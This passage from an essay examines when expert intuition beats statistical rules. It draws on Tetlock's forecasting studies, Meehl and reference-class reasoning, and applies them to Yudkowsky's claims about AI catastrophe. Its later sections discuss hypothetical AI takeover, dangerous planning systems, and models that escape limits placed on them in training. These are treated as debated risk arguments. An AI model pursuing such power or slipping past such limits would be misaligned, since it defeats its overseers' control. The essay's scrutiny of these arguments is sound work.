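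The same passage compares the average expert to a dart-throwing chimpanzee, which became the popular summary of the study. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the comparison depends on the questions, since Tetlock's were hard and a chimpanzee would do terribly on easy ones. Tetlock has since complained that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did.

Because the experts in the study did no better than newspaper readers, Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. But if statistical models predicted the same events much better than the experts did, the events had regularities that the experts failed to use. This looks like an environment of low rather than zero validity, with poor feedback, where Kahneman and Klein would expect rules to outperform experts.

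Practice with scored forecasts also seems to help on political questions. In a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, Tetlock's group put its most accurate forecasters into teams. Tetlock reports in *Who is good?* that these teams beat the average of all forecasters by 65% and two prediction markets by 20% to 35%. He was describing his own project's success, and choosing people by their records is different from teaching them. But neither selection nor practice would have worked if the questions had been unpredictable.

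### Forecasts over 25 years

The 2005 study covered forecasts of up to about five years. Longer forecasts are rarely testable, partly because many are too vague to score, as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found when it reviewed old long-range forecasts. But Tetlock had also asked a few people in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could check them. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

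The questions were about things that change slowly. One set was about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the other was about which countries' borders would change. The forecasters took about a minute over each country. Tetlock's group used the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores .01 if the event happens and .81 if it doesn't. The average scores were as follows.

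| | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the topic | .034 | .097 |
| Other forecasters | .057 | .092 |
| Always giving the average frequency | .08 | .13 |

The average frequency in the last row is a demanding standard, because nobody in 1997 could have known how often these events would happen. Experts on nuclear proliferation easily beat it, and they clearly beat the non-experts too. When they gave a country a better than even chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, though both groups beat the average frequency.

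Forecasts on both topics were less accurate for more distant dates. The error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders, where expertise had not helped, as for nuclear weapons.

The evidence for the experts' advantage is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Only four experts took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the results on the nuclear questions depended on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical test treated 126 combinations of country, year of asking and period as separate cases, though a ten-year forecast overlaps with a 25-year one. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose questions on which forecasters had a realistic chance of success. Still, the specialists knew something useful about events up to 25 years away, which contradicts the view that nobody can.

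They also checked whether people's forecasts were consistent with one another, which requires no outcomes. If an event has probability *f* in each period and the risk stays constant, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

A 10% chance over five years therefore implies about a 41% chance over 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it by less than the formula requires. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula. Departing from it is not always an error, because a risk can fall over time, but a forecaster who does so should be able to say why.

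The forecasts of nuclear war are harder to interpret. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. None was used, so the experts got the better score. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the experts would have scored worse than the others if there had been a nuclear war. When an event does not happen in the period being scored, whoever gave it the lowest probability gets the best score.

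Specialists do not always lean toward reassurance. In the 2005 study, experts overestimated the chance of rare events more than people from outside the field did, according to a summary by the investment-research firm CXO Advisory. Both groups overestimated the risk of nuclear proliferation, but the experts did so by less.

### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, thought that accounts like Simon's misdescribed skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience the driver also listens to the engine, then begins to see at once what matters in the traffic, and finally drives without deliberating. The Dreyfuses denied that the expert still follows the rules unconsciously. On their view, the expert responds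 to a new situation by its overall resemblance to earlier ones, without breaking any of them into features. If they are right, Klein's interviewers never recover what an expert nurse knows and only produce rules for beginners.

The Dreyfuses had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud to him about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. They also cited Air Force instructors who taught trainee pilots to scan the instruments in a fixed order. Recordings of eye movements showed that the instructors did not follow that order themselves.

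Neither observation counts against Simon. A master who recognizes good moves without calculating them should still be able to play well while doing simple arithmetic, and Kahneman and Klein also expect experts to describe their own methods inaccurately. Deciding between the two theories requires cases where their predictions differ.

A study of skin diseases comes closer. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004), as described by Larrick and Feiler, gave doctors a photograph, an accurate list of every sign visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors made better diagnoses when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than with the photograph alone, even when they saw both. This fits the Dreyfuses' idea that breaking a case into features destroys the expert's view of the whole. But many of the listed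 signs were irrelevant to the diagnosis, and Larrick and Feiler think that the experts' usual way of looking led them to the relevant signs and past the others. Giving experts a list of only the relevant signs would help to decide between these explanations. If that list also made them less accurate, the Dreyfuses' explanation would be much more plausible.

Chess provides evidence on the other side. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled the experiments on randomly scattered pieces and found that masters remembered them slightly better than weaker players, contrary to the original result. Masters who have stored thousands of small patterns would recognize the few that appear on a scrambled board by chance, but they should find nothing familiar there if they respond only to whole situations. Gobet and Simon also proposed that masters combine small patterns into larger templates, which could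 explain why an expert seems to take in a position all at once. According to *Context Matters in Expert Performance* (Robinson et al., 2022), Gobet and Philippe Chassy later used this template theory to explain expert intuition.

The strongest test would be to teach new nurses the cues. If nurses who learned the early signs of infection in Crandall's course detected it as soon as the veterans did, there would be little reason to think the veterans also rely on a skill that cannot be divided into cues. Kahneman and Klein do not report how well the course's graduates did.

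For someone deciding whether to trust an expert's intuition, the dispute matters less than it might seem. The Dreyfuses' expert also has to live through many real situations and feel the results, so their theory gives no more support than Simon's to an intuition formed without feedback. They differ over what to think when an expert can't explain an intuition even under careful questioning. Simon's account makes that somewhat surprising, since there should be cues to find, while the Dreyfuses would expect it of the best experts.

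### A master's move and a quiet fire

Kahneman and Klein add that finding an answer and recognizing it are different abilities. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own, but weaker players could see that a move was right once someone led them through it. Similarly, few people quickly find the word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*, but almost everyone accepts *sky* when they hear it.

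An expert with an insight their colleagues have missed should therefore often be able to convince competent colleagues of it, even without being able to explain how they arrived at it. If colleagues who follow every step remain unconvinced, that is some evidence against the insight. Their agreement is weaker evidence in a field where nobody can check the steps. A chess player can try the replies on the board, but listeners may accept an account of the next 20 years just because it is fluent. One could test listeners by mixing real experts' forecasts with plausible wrong ones, all about events already settled but unfamiliar to them, and seeing whether they could tell which was which.

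Experts can also notice that a situation is abnormal before they know what is wrong. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein tells of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as it should have. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known existed. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. By questioning him, Klein found that the living room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire and too quiet, because the floor was muffling the noise.

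The lieutenant's story is one remembered success, and Klein does not count how often lieutenants felt uneasy and nothing happened. But it fits a distinction that he and Kahneman draw. Experts can be good at noticing when events break a familiar pattern, although people are poor at telling which of their own intuitions to trust. The lieutenant knew how kitchen fires behave, so his sense that this one was wrong deserved attention. But he did not know there was a basement, so any prediction he made about what would happen next would have been much less reliable than his unease.

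## Single cases and events without precedent

The lieutenant could tell something was wrong with the kitchen fire because he had fought many ordinary ones. Nobody has seen advanced AI cause a catastrophe, and people on both sides of the dispute sometimes conclude that past frequencies are useless for judging the danger. In the 1940s, psychologists argued about a milder version of this question, whether frequencies among many people help predict the outcome for one person.

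### The objection that every case is unique

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it is a fatal mistake to conclude that a particular young man among them has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, the young man is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and anyone who knew all the causes in his case could tell which. Recht, who quotes the passage, points out that Allport went on to speak of the young man's "chances," a word about probability.

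Allport may have been right about the causes, but no forecaster knows all of them. A probability can describe what someone should expect given the little they know. For someone who knows only that a young man is a delinquent from a broken home, 80% is a sensible estimate.

In 1952 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, an early advocate of randomized trials, answered doctors who objected to statistics on the grounds that each patient is unique. He asked how, in that case, a doctor could base treatment on what happened to other patients. Doctors prefer one method to another because of what they have seen happen before, whether in two or three cases or in twenty, so the objection would rule out clinical judgment as well as statistics. Hill's reply also applies to AI. If nothing in the past bears on advanced AI, then people's intuitions about it are undermined too, because they formed those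 intuitions from past experience.

Grove and Meehl also give the example of a dictator who makes a prisoner play Russian roulette but lets him choose between two revolvers. One has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. If he survives, he goes free. The prisoner will play only once, so the odds cannot average out over a series of trials. Even so, the choice of gun would matter to anyone who wanted to live.

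The example works because the prisoner knows how many rounds each revolver holds, can assume that every chamber is equally likely to come up, and has no doubt about what a live round will do. If the dictator offered him two closed revolvers and refused to say how he had loaded them, the prisoner would have no reason to prefer either. The example shows that known odds should guide a choice even when there is only one trial, but it doesn't help in finding odds that nobody knows.

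### Four kinds of new case

Grove and Meehl acknowledge that almost every event is unique if described fully. All explosions obey the laws of chemistry, even though no two are alike. Forecasters need to consider how a new case connects to what people already know, and it can connect in several ways.

Most single cases are new members of a well-recorded class. A man of 75 who applies for life insurance is unlike anyone else, but insurers have records of many men of 75. Actuarial rules work best for such cases. An insurer can't know from a rule whether this man will die next year, but if it uses the rule for all its customers, it will charge about the right premiums.

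Suppose a town's records show three great floods in 100 years. The obvious estimate is a 3% risk each year, but a steady risk anywhere between about 0.6% and 8.8% could plausibly have produced three floods. A rule can give the town this rough rate and its range, but three floods are too few to show which of a dozen warning signs matter. If the town had no floods on record, a yearly risk of up to about 3% would still be plausible, so the clean record would be limited reassurance. The record for AI is shorter still, since the years before anyone had a system capable of seizing control don't count as trials.

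People can also predict a new event when they understand the mechanisms behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, gives the example of the Moon landing in a 2008 dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. Very few possible arrangements of metal and fuel could land on the Moon, so the engineers must have known in advance which designs would work. Their calculations were a mechanical rule, but not an actuarial one, because they had no success rate from past landings to consult. The rule was trustworthy because they had tested the parts.

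Grove and Meehl explain that nobody needs statistics on professors in hip casts to predict what the professor with the broken leg will do. The prediction is nearly certain because anyone can see the cast and everyone agrees about how it limits movement. Most of the special circumstances that clinicians cite to overrule a formula are harder to observe, and there is less agreement about their effects.

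In the hardest cases, the event is new and people disagree about the mechanisms. For example, in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he and the economist Robin Hanson discussed whether an alien civilization that received a radio message from Earth would harm us. Hanson thought the obvious guide was how earlier contacts had gone. Yudkowsky asked why we shouldn't extrapolate from the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as the parties' technology improved, and so expect extremely peaceful aliens. Either idea could serve as a rule, but nobody can check which rule works.

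Catastrophe from advanced AI is mostly of this last kind. Researchers disagree about what goals training would give a powerful system, how fast such a system could improve itself, and whether people would notice a problem in time. Some narrower questions are easier. For example, trend rules for AI progress can be scored because new systems appear every few months.

### Which past cases to count

Even in a well-recorded class, a forecaster has to decide which past cases to compare with the new one. These cases are the *reference class*, and different classes give different answers. Grove and Meehl use the example of Meehl's own chance of dying in the next year. Insurers had a great deal of data on white men of 75, as he was. Taking his damaged heart valve into account raised the figure. Adding that he wasn't overweight, walked five miles a day and had given up smoking lowered it, and adding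 his thickened heart muscle raised it again. Each figure was a correct frequency for its class. Grove and Meehl write that there are "as many probabilities as there are reference classes."

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's solution was to use the narrowest class that still has enough cases for a stable frequency. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory because a frequency steadies gradually as cases accumulate, with no definite point at which it becomes stable. Classes also shrink quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person define 1,024 classes, so 10,000 records would average only about ten people per class. If the true risk in one of those classes were 20%, the frequency among ten people would typically be off by about 13 percentage points.

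An insurer can handle this problem by trying several ways of classifying its customers and checking which one best predicts the next few thousand deaths. When no outcomes are available, people have to choose the class by judgment, and the long argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky shows how much can depend on that choice.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The argument uses a distinction that Kahneman drew with the psychologist Amos Tversky. Forecasters take the *inside view* when they predict how a project will go from its own plan and likely obstacles, and the *outside view* when they look at how similar projects turned out. The outside view tends to be more accurate for everyday tasks. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people simply asked for a date expected to finish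 four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about whether this lesson applies to AI on a mailing list in October 2005. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, claimed that no past situation was similar enough to advanced AI. An outside view needed cases that were nearly repeated draws from the same source, and he thought there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson proposed a class anyway. He would collect all the occasions on which someone had predicted an event and called it unlike anything before, and count how often the event had happened. Yudkowsky answered that people who choose a class after they have framed the question will let the answer they want shape the choice. Why not use predictions about technology, he asked, or predictions by people whose names end in N? (Hanson's would qualify.)

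Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. He cited research of the kind Meehl began, in which simple linear models outperformed human intuition, but he applied it too broadly. Those models succeeded on tasks where researchers could score many cases and knew the direction of each cue's relationship to the outcome. There was no data yet for Hanson's proposed reference class, and the two men could not agree that it was the right one.

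In 2008 Hanson offered a quantitative reference class of past transitions to faster growth. As Yudkowsky summarizes it, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Human hunters later doubled in number every 230,000 years and farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson inferred that the next period of growth might have a doubling time of one or two weeks. He also thought that the earlier transitions gave little support to the fear that one small AI project would take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to design better AIs might do so within weeks or even hours, according to Haggstrom (2013), who describes the book that collects their debate.

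Hanson's series contains only three jumps, and its figures measure different things, from brain size to the size of the economy. Dividing 15 years by the size of each earlier jump gives doubling times from about three weeks to three months, so even someone who accepts his reference class has to choose how to extrapolate from it.

A commenter on the website LessWrong put the expectation of an AI revolution in the same reference class as past beliefs that a new world was coming, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky wrote that, if he had to choose, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the change from evolution to human design. Those comparisons suggest that anyone who expects things to continue much as before will greatly underestimate the change. He called this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis" and said that after the event people would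 declare that it had resembled whichever class turned out to fit.

Hanson claimed less for his method than this criticism suggests. In *Parsing The Parable* (2008), his answer to the dialogue, he denied that his outside view was the only one or the best one, or that it overrode every inside view. He thought the two approaches were usually about equally valuable. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his series of growth periods did not continue, he put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. He argued that greater uncertainty weakens the inside view too, since anyone imagining how an AI would develop has to decide which factors to include and how much each one matters.

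Yudkowsky was right that when people disagree about the reference class, the choice of class largely determines the forecast, but it doesn't follow that imagining the mechanism is any more reliable. A commenter on his essay *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) made this point using the statistical concept of exchangeability. Cases are *exchangeable* if shuffling their labels would not change what a forecaster expects before seeing the outcomes. Students' essays are roughly exchangeable, which is why a student's past delays are a good guide to the next one, but the invention of farming and the invention of self-improving AI are not exchangeable. For rare and complicated events, the commenter saw little justification for an outside view and none for an inside view.

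One way to make such comparisons less arbitrary is to use several. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view," as a reminder that there are others. Another way is to begin with a broad class and argue openly for any departure from it. The research group AI Impacts does this in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of human abilities). The group finds that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare in the history of technology. It then examines reasons to expect AGI to be an exception and finds them unconvincing, though not decisively so. Readers who disagree can point to the reason they find stronger. But anyone who does not see AGI as one more technology will reject the starting point.

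### Why averaged scores favor the rule

In his 2025 paper, Recht explains in general terms why past cases are such a good guide when they are available. He starts with the conditions of Meehl's question, in which the possible outcomes are few, the forecaster works from recorded data, and someone scores the predictions and averages the scores.

Suppose *N* people each have a record *x* and an outcome that is either 1 or 0, such as reoffending or not. The score *S*(*p*, *y*) measures how bad a prediction *p* was when the outcome was *y*. A forecaster who works only from the records has to give everyone with the same record the same prediction, which we can write as *p*(*x*). Now sort the people into groups with identical records. If *n*ₓ people have the record *x*, and a share *q*ₓ of them had the outcome 1, the average score is

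Σₓ (*n*ₓ/*N*) · [*q*ₓ · *S*(*p*(*x*), 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) · *S*(*p*(*x*), 0)].

Each group has its own bracket, so the forecaster can choose the best prediction for each group separately. Apart from the scoring method and the prediction itself, the bracket contains only *q*ₓ. The best prediction therefore depends only on how often the outcome occurred among people with that record. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between prediction and outcome, the bracket works out to

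(*p* − *q*ₓ)² + *q*ₓ(1 − *q*ₓ).

The second term does not depend on the prediction, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*ₓ. If 30 of 100 parolees with identical records reoffend, a forecaster who gives all of them a 30% risk scores .21. Suppose a clinician with the same records goes by intuition and gives half of the men 10% and the other half 50%. If the intuition has no basis and 15 men in each half reoffend, the clinician scores .25, which is worse.

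Recht calls this *metrical determinism* because the choice of how to score predictions determines which method is best. He argues that once everyone agrees to judge by averages, the outcome is already decided.

His argument explains a good deal, but Meehl's finding does not follow from the scoring alone. The shares *q*ₓ in the formula come from the outcomes themselves, whereas a real rule has to estimate them from earlier cases. A rule fitted to a small or unusual sample could easily do worse than a clinician. The formula also covers only forecasters who see nothing beyond the record, so no one could have predicted from it that clinicians with extra information would rarely beat the rule.

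Recht also describes the limits of rules. Meehl thought that clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, which have no short list of answers. A rule may rest on too many facts, too few or the wrong ones, and records about people often have gaps. Rules also go stale as the population changes. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within a few years. Practitioners who always defer to a rule may also lose the skill needed to notice when it fails.

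All of this assumes that new cases resemble old ones. If the outcomes are completely unlike past experience, Recht writes, "both the clinician and the actuary are stuck." For a single event without precedent, the group of like cases has only one member, so *q*ₓ is either 0 or 1. The best prediction is then to be certain of the right outcome, as Allport said of his delinquent, but nobody can know which outcome that is until the event happens or fails to happen.

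### Which conclusion survives

The conclusion that rules should replace experts has little support when an event has no precedent. Someone can write a rule for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the studies in Grove's tally offer no evidence that it would be more accurate than the experts it replaced.

An expert's untested tacit judgment deserves little weight if the expert has had no feedback on the question and has no other source of reliability, even when no better method exists. Without feedback, an expert whose feeling was wrong would have had no chance to find out, so the strength of the feeling is weak evidence about the danger.

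As a rough illustration of "little weight", suppose experienced researchers would feel strong alarm they couldn't explain 70% of the time if the danger were real and 50% of the time if it were not. Someone who put the danger at 10% based on the stated arguments should then raise that to about 13% after learning that one researcher feels this alarm. An engineer's unexplained calm, if equally informative in the other direction, would lower the estimate from 10% to about 7%. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without outcomes. Anyone who thinks the feelings are far more informative than this would need a reason.

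Where no rule exists, an expert's judgment may be the best guide available, and a listener who must act can reasonably give it some weight. But the lack of an alternative does not make that judgment more accurate, and it can still be a poor guide.

Discounting intuitions does not favor people who appeal to the past, either. The feeling that AI is obviously just another technology, or just another prophecy of doom, is also a tacit judgment about which events are alike. Yudkowsky mocks this kind of judgment in a dialogue where Plato finds it self-evident that death resembles sleep and concludes that souls live on in Hades. The other character replies that life might as easily resemble a candle, which burns down and does not light again. Unless someone can explain why a reference class is the right one, their confidence in it should be discounted as much as an alarmed researcher's foreboding.

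### Understanding in place of feedback

The best argument against discounting expert intuitions is that people sometimes understand how a thing works well enough to predict what they have never seen. The engineers of the Moon landing had no feedback from earlier landings, but ignoring them would have been foolish.

They did have feedback, however, on engines, materials and the laws of motion. Plato makes this objection in Yudkowsky's dialogue, saying that we trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have succeeded many times before. The other character concedes that a first prototype works only when its builders understand the parts very precisely, and that if they don't, they will usually understand the whole even less. Recht's example of surgery on a new condition is similar. An experienced surgeon has learned from hundreds of operations how tissue bleeds and heals, so the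 surgeon's sense that something is going wrong deserves trust even when the patient's disease is unknown. The surgeon's hunch about whether the patient will be alive in five years deserves much less trust. Researchers who train AI systems every day may likewise have good intuitions about how the next training run will go, but not about how people would fare against a system more capable than themselves.

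In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky claims more modestly that reasoning about mechanisms can sometimes show the direction of a change, though not its size or date. His example is Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per dollar. Human engineers produced that growth, so he thought it a mistake to extend the curve past the point where machines that think a million times faster take over the engineering. He expected progress to speed up but would not say by how much. He calls such reasoning "deep," in contrast to extending a pattern without asking what causes it.

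This is a good argument for doubting that the curve would keep its shape. But a commenter replied that computers already help to design chips, and that each generation needs more of their help just to keep up the old pace, so faster machines might only maintain the trend. Yudkowsky answered that he was predicting a speedup from its causes while the commenter was only extending a graph, and admitted that he knew no systematic way to resolve the disagreement. People who reason from mechanisms can therefore reach the same kind of impasse as people who argue about reference classes. Yudkowsky also wondered how often reasoning from causes had beaten simple extrapolation when the underlying causes changed, and could not think of a historical case to check.

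One of Yudkowsky's own claims from that year has since been tested, at least loosely. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he wrote that building a neural network and expecting it to think was like building a computer shaped like a little person and hoping it would walk, unless the network was as similar to a human brain as human brains are to one another. Neural networks that only loosely resemble the brain now underlie the most capable AI systems, and a later commenter remarked that the passage had "aged poorly." Yudkowsky was attacking the idea that resembling a brain was enough, which could be bad reasoning even if the networks worked, and people still disagree about whether these systems think. But readers who took the passage as a forecast would have expected much less from neural networks than they have delivered. A single miss is too little to establish a track record, as a single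 hit would be, so it mainly shows that a confident argument about causes can mislead.

Understanding a mechanism also helps most when the expert can explain it. The engineers could show their calculations, and other engineers could check them. A researcher who can explain why a certain kind of training would produce a dangerous system has given an argument, and the reasons for discounting expert intuitions do not weaken it. If the researcher cannot state their understanding, nobody else can check its parts, and only a record of successful predictions could show that it is more than a feeling.

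## Claims of tacit insight about AI risk

Nobody has a record of successful predictions about AI catastrophes, but some people on both sides hold very confident views, and a few have said that their confidence rests on an understanding they could not pass on. The fullest example is a series of written conversations that Yudkowsky held in autumn 2021 with AI safety researchers less pessimistic than he was. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found, published the transcripts almost unedited. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any one argument in them his main one, because he had fitted his replies to the other person's questions.

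### Homework exercises

In September, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued about whether an AI system could excel at mathematics or science without also being good at pursuing goals in the world. Ngo thought it could, at least up to some level beyond human ability. People might then use such systems to work on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, before anyone built a system able to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that both abilities rely on much the same patterns of thinking. In his comparison, a system trained to drive red cars would be very close to being able to drive blue ones.

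When Ngo asked what the shared patterns were, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining them to anyone. He said listeners might have to do "homework exercises" to see how one structure turns up in many places, and he had not worked out what the exercises should be. He thought he had needed fewer himself because of a particular mathematical talent. Some children, he said, can see from 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 that the order of adding never matters, while others have to see it with apples and then again with money.

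He did describe the exercises that had worked for him. Thinking about human intelligence and evolution had not been enough. His third example was an unpublished story he had written about time travel, in which events had to arrange themselves so that history stayed consistent. This constraint killed the people who built the time machine, because they would otherwise have interfered. Nothing was thinking or planning, yet the effect was the same as if something had been. He concluded that a strong search for an outcome is dangerous, whatever kind of mind or mechanism does the searching, because certain actions would bring that outcome about.

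Most of this resembles the case of the radiologist and the student. Yudkowsky has written about his grounds at great length and thinks most of his audience has not yet learned to see what he sees. The missing exercises are grounds he has not yet stated. A later conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to the case of the remembered face, where nobody can state the grounds. Yudkowsky worried that people might need to have made real discoveries before they could feel a certain kind of abstract point on a "gut level." He also thought that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, and that universities can't produce it by spending more money.

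Some of his grounds were secret rather than tacit. He told Ngo that he had specific ideas about how to build artificial general intelligence. If they were right, publishing them would harm the world, and if they were wrong, an argument based on them would prove nothing. A listener can't check a secret argument any more than a tacit one, but someone with a secret idea could deposit a sealed copy for others to open later, or show it to a person whom both sides trust.

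The comparison with radiology also suggests asking whether the insight can be taught and checked. Medical students learn to see the lungs in an X-ray after some weeks, and surgeons can check what the X-ray seemed to show. Yudkowsky, by contrast, said that his readers had mostly not absorbed the principles he was trying to convey and had come away with "a vague spirit of how to reason and argue." That could mean either that the principles are very hard to learn or that they contain less than he believes.

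### Ruling out plans in advance

Yudkowsky often compared plans for safe AI to designs for perpetual motion machines. A physicist can reject a new design without finding the faulty part, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every such machine. Yudkowsky complained that when he talked people out of one design, they came back with a more complicated one whose flaw they could no longer understand. Some of his readers call the physicist's sort of understanding *deep knowledge*, a grasp of principles that rules out many plans at once.

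He applied it to a proposal of Ngo's for a system that would write plans for people to read and would not carry them out. His reply has steps that anyone can examine:

- A plan is a set of actions chosen because they lead to a certain outcome.
- Anything that produces very powerful plans must therefore be good at finding actions that bring about outcomes.
- The danger comes from the strength of that search, so it remains when a person carries out the plan.

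Yudkowsky granted that a planner trained only on hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer. But if someone described the real world to it as another hypothetical, it would become dangerous without any internal change.

The argument that building a powerful planner would end in disaster is stated explicitly, and its merits don't depend on who makes it. It is plausible that powerful plans require a strong search, but much less clear how likely building such a planner is to end in disaster. One reader compared the argument to saying that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone, and wanted an account of which operations would set off the disaster.

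Yudkowsky's own statements also limit the comparison with perpetual motion. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence ruled out "very very little," and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that thought 2 + 2 = 5. He expected disaster because people would have to do certain dangerous things correctly on the first try, before easier and more dangerous methods spread. On his account, safe AI is possible but very hard to achieve in time, whereas a perpetual motion machine is impossible however much time its inventor has. A claim about difficulty needs a probability, and his argument about plans does not supply one, so a listener who adopts his near-certainty has to take it largely on trust.

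To test the understanding itself, Ngo asked what advance predictions it had produced. In the transcript of a November conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was treating two kinds of idea alike. He argued that Newton's theory of gravity needed successful predictions, such as the existence of Neptune, to be accepted, but that nobody expects such predictions from probability theory or calculus. He thought Ngo should ask how we know that real AI systems will end up close to the abstraction. This is a fair correction, but that question is about the world, so answering it also requires evidence.

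Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense, and that predictions would help him tell a precise concept from a suggestive metaphor. The investor George Soros can say that many events follow from his theory of reflexivity, but the theory is too loosely defined to yield reliable predictions. Ngo could not yet tell whether Yudkowsky's concept was any better. He agreed that applying calculus to planetary motion leaves little room for confusion, but people can easily get confused when they apply evolutionary theory to human culture. Yudkowsky's idea seems closer to the second case.

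In the later conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI systems would be able to do before reaching general intelligence. Yudkowsky could not think of any notable predictions, and said his model was not supposed to provide them except in rare flashes. In September he had claimed one partial success. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specialized fields, and the language model GPT-3 turned out to be more general than either man had argued. This is some evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, but it concerns how general AI systems are, not whether they will be dangerous.

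### Learning more and agreeing more

Yudkowsky also made an argument aimed at people who lack his understanding. He said that those who don't know what proving theorems and manipulating people have in common will think the two abilities are easier to separate than they are. He added that they can notice this bias and correct for it now, without knowing the details.

The logic is sound, since someone's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each is. A person who puts a danger at 10%, but expects that further study will leave them at either 15% or 40%, should already be above 10%. But it is hard to know whether learning more would raise or lower the estimate. Ngo pointed out that people who don't understand how abilities work may also lump them together, and Yudkowsky agreed. He said that someone who knew nothing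 of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any sentient being both sees and hears. Since ignorance can distort the estimate either way, the listener still has to rely on Yudkowsky's judgment of which distortion is larger.

Ngo had also become less convinced by one of the arguments after learning more about it. He once found it fairly compelling that AI would advance quickly because humans had outstripped other animals very quickly. After studying how humans did it, he thought much of the speed came from a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have advantages humans lacked, such as the ability to run on more and more hardware. Ngo said he had come to believe this argument less too after looking into the details. One person's experience can't refute a claim about what most people would conclude, but it is relevant evidence.

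### Security mindset

Another skill that Yudkowsky thinks most people lack is the *security mindset*. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, following the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, defines it as thinking about how to make things fail, whereas engineers normally think about how to make them work. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, distinguishes it from merely worrying a lot. Suppose a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file. A worried designer imagines ways an attacker could read the file and blocks each one. A designer with a security mindset dislikes having to assume that nobody can read the file, and looks for a way to check passwords without storing them.

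Yudkowsky used the skill on one of Ngo's ideas. Ngo thought that developers could keep a system from making long-term plans by training it where a long attention span didn't help. Yudkowsky replied that the system might still pick up traces of past events from whatever it could see. He recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL, trained to attend to roughly 380 pieces of text, had handled about 4,000.

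Other people can check an expert's objection to a particular plan. Finding the flaw may take rare talent, but seeing it once someone points it out takes much less, just as weaker chess players can follow a grandmaster's move. Listeners have to trust the expert only when the expert predicts that the next plan will also have a fatal flaw, since nobody has found that flaw yet.

In computer security, such predictions have often earned trust. Attackers break into systems often, and a successful break-in is hard to dispute. Browser developers treat certain kinds of crash as security holes without waiting for proof, because thousands of similar crashes have led to real attacks. A security expert's bad feeling about a program therefore comes from experience in a valid environment with clear feedback. Defenders of the alarmed view say this practice carries over to AI, because designers in both fields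 must anticipate something clever that gets around their intentions.

Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, disputed applying intuitions from computer security to AI in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Attackers study a defense and adapt to it, so a method that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. The process that trains an AI system doesn't adapt in this way. Pope wrote that a training method that gives the system good values 99% of the time won't be any less reliable the next time it is used, and is very close to a full solution. He added that machine learning has produced so many strange results that people should be wary of applying intuitions from any other field.

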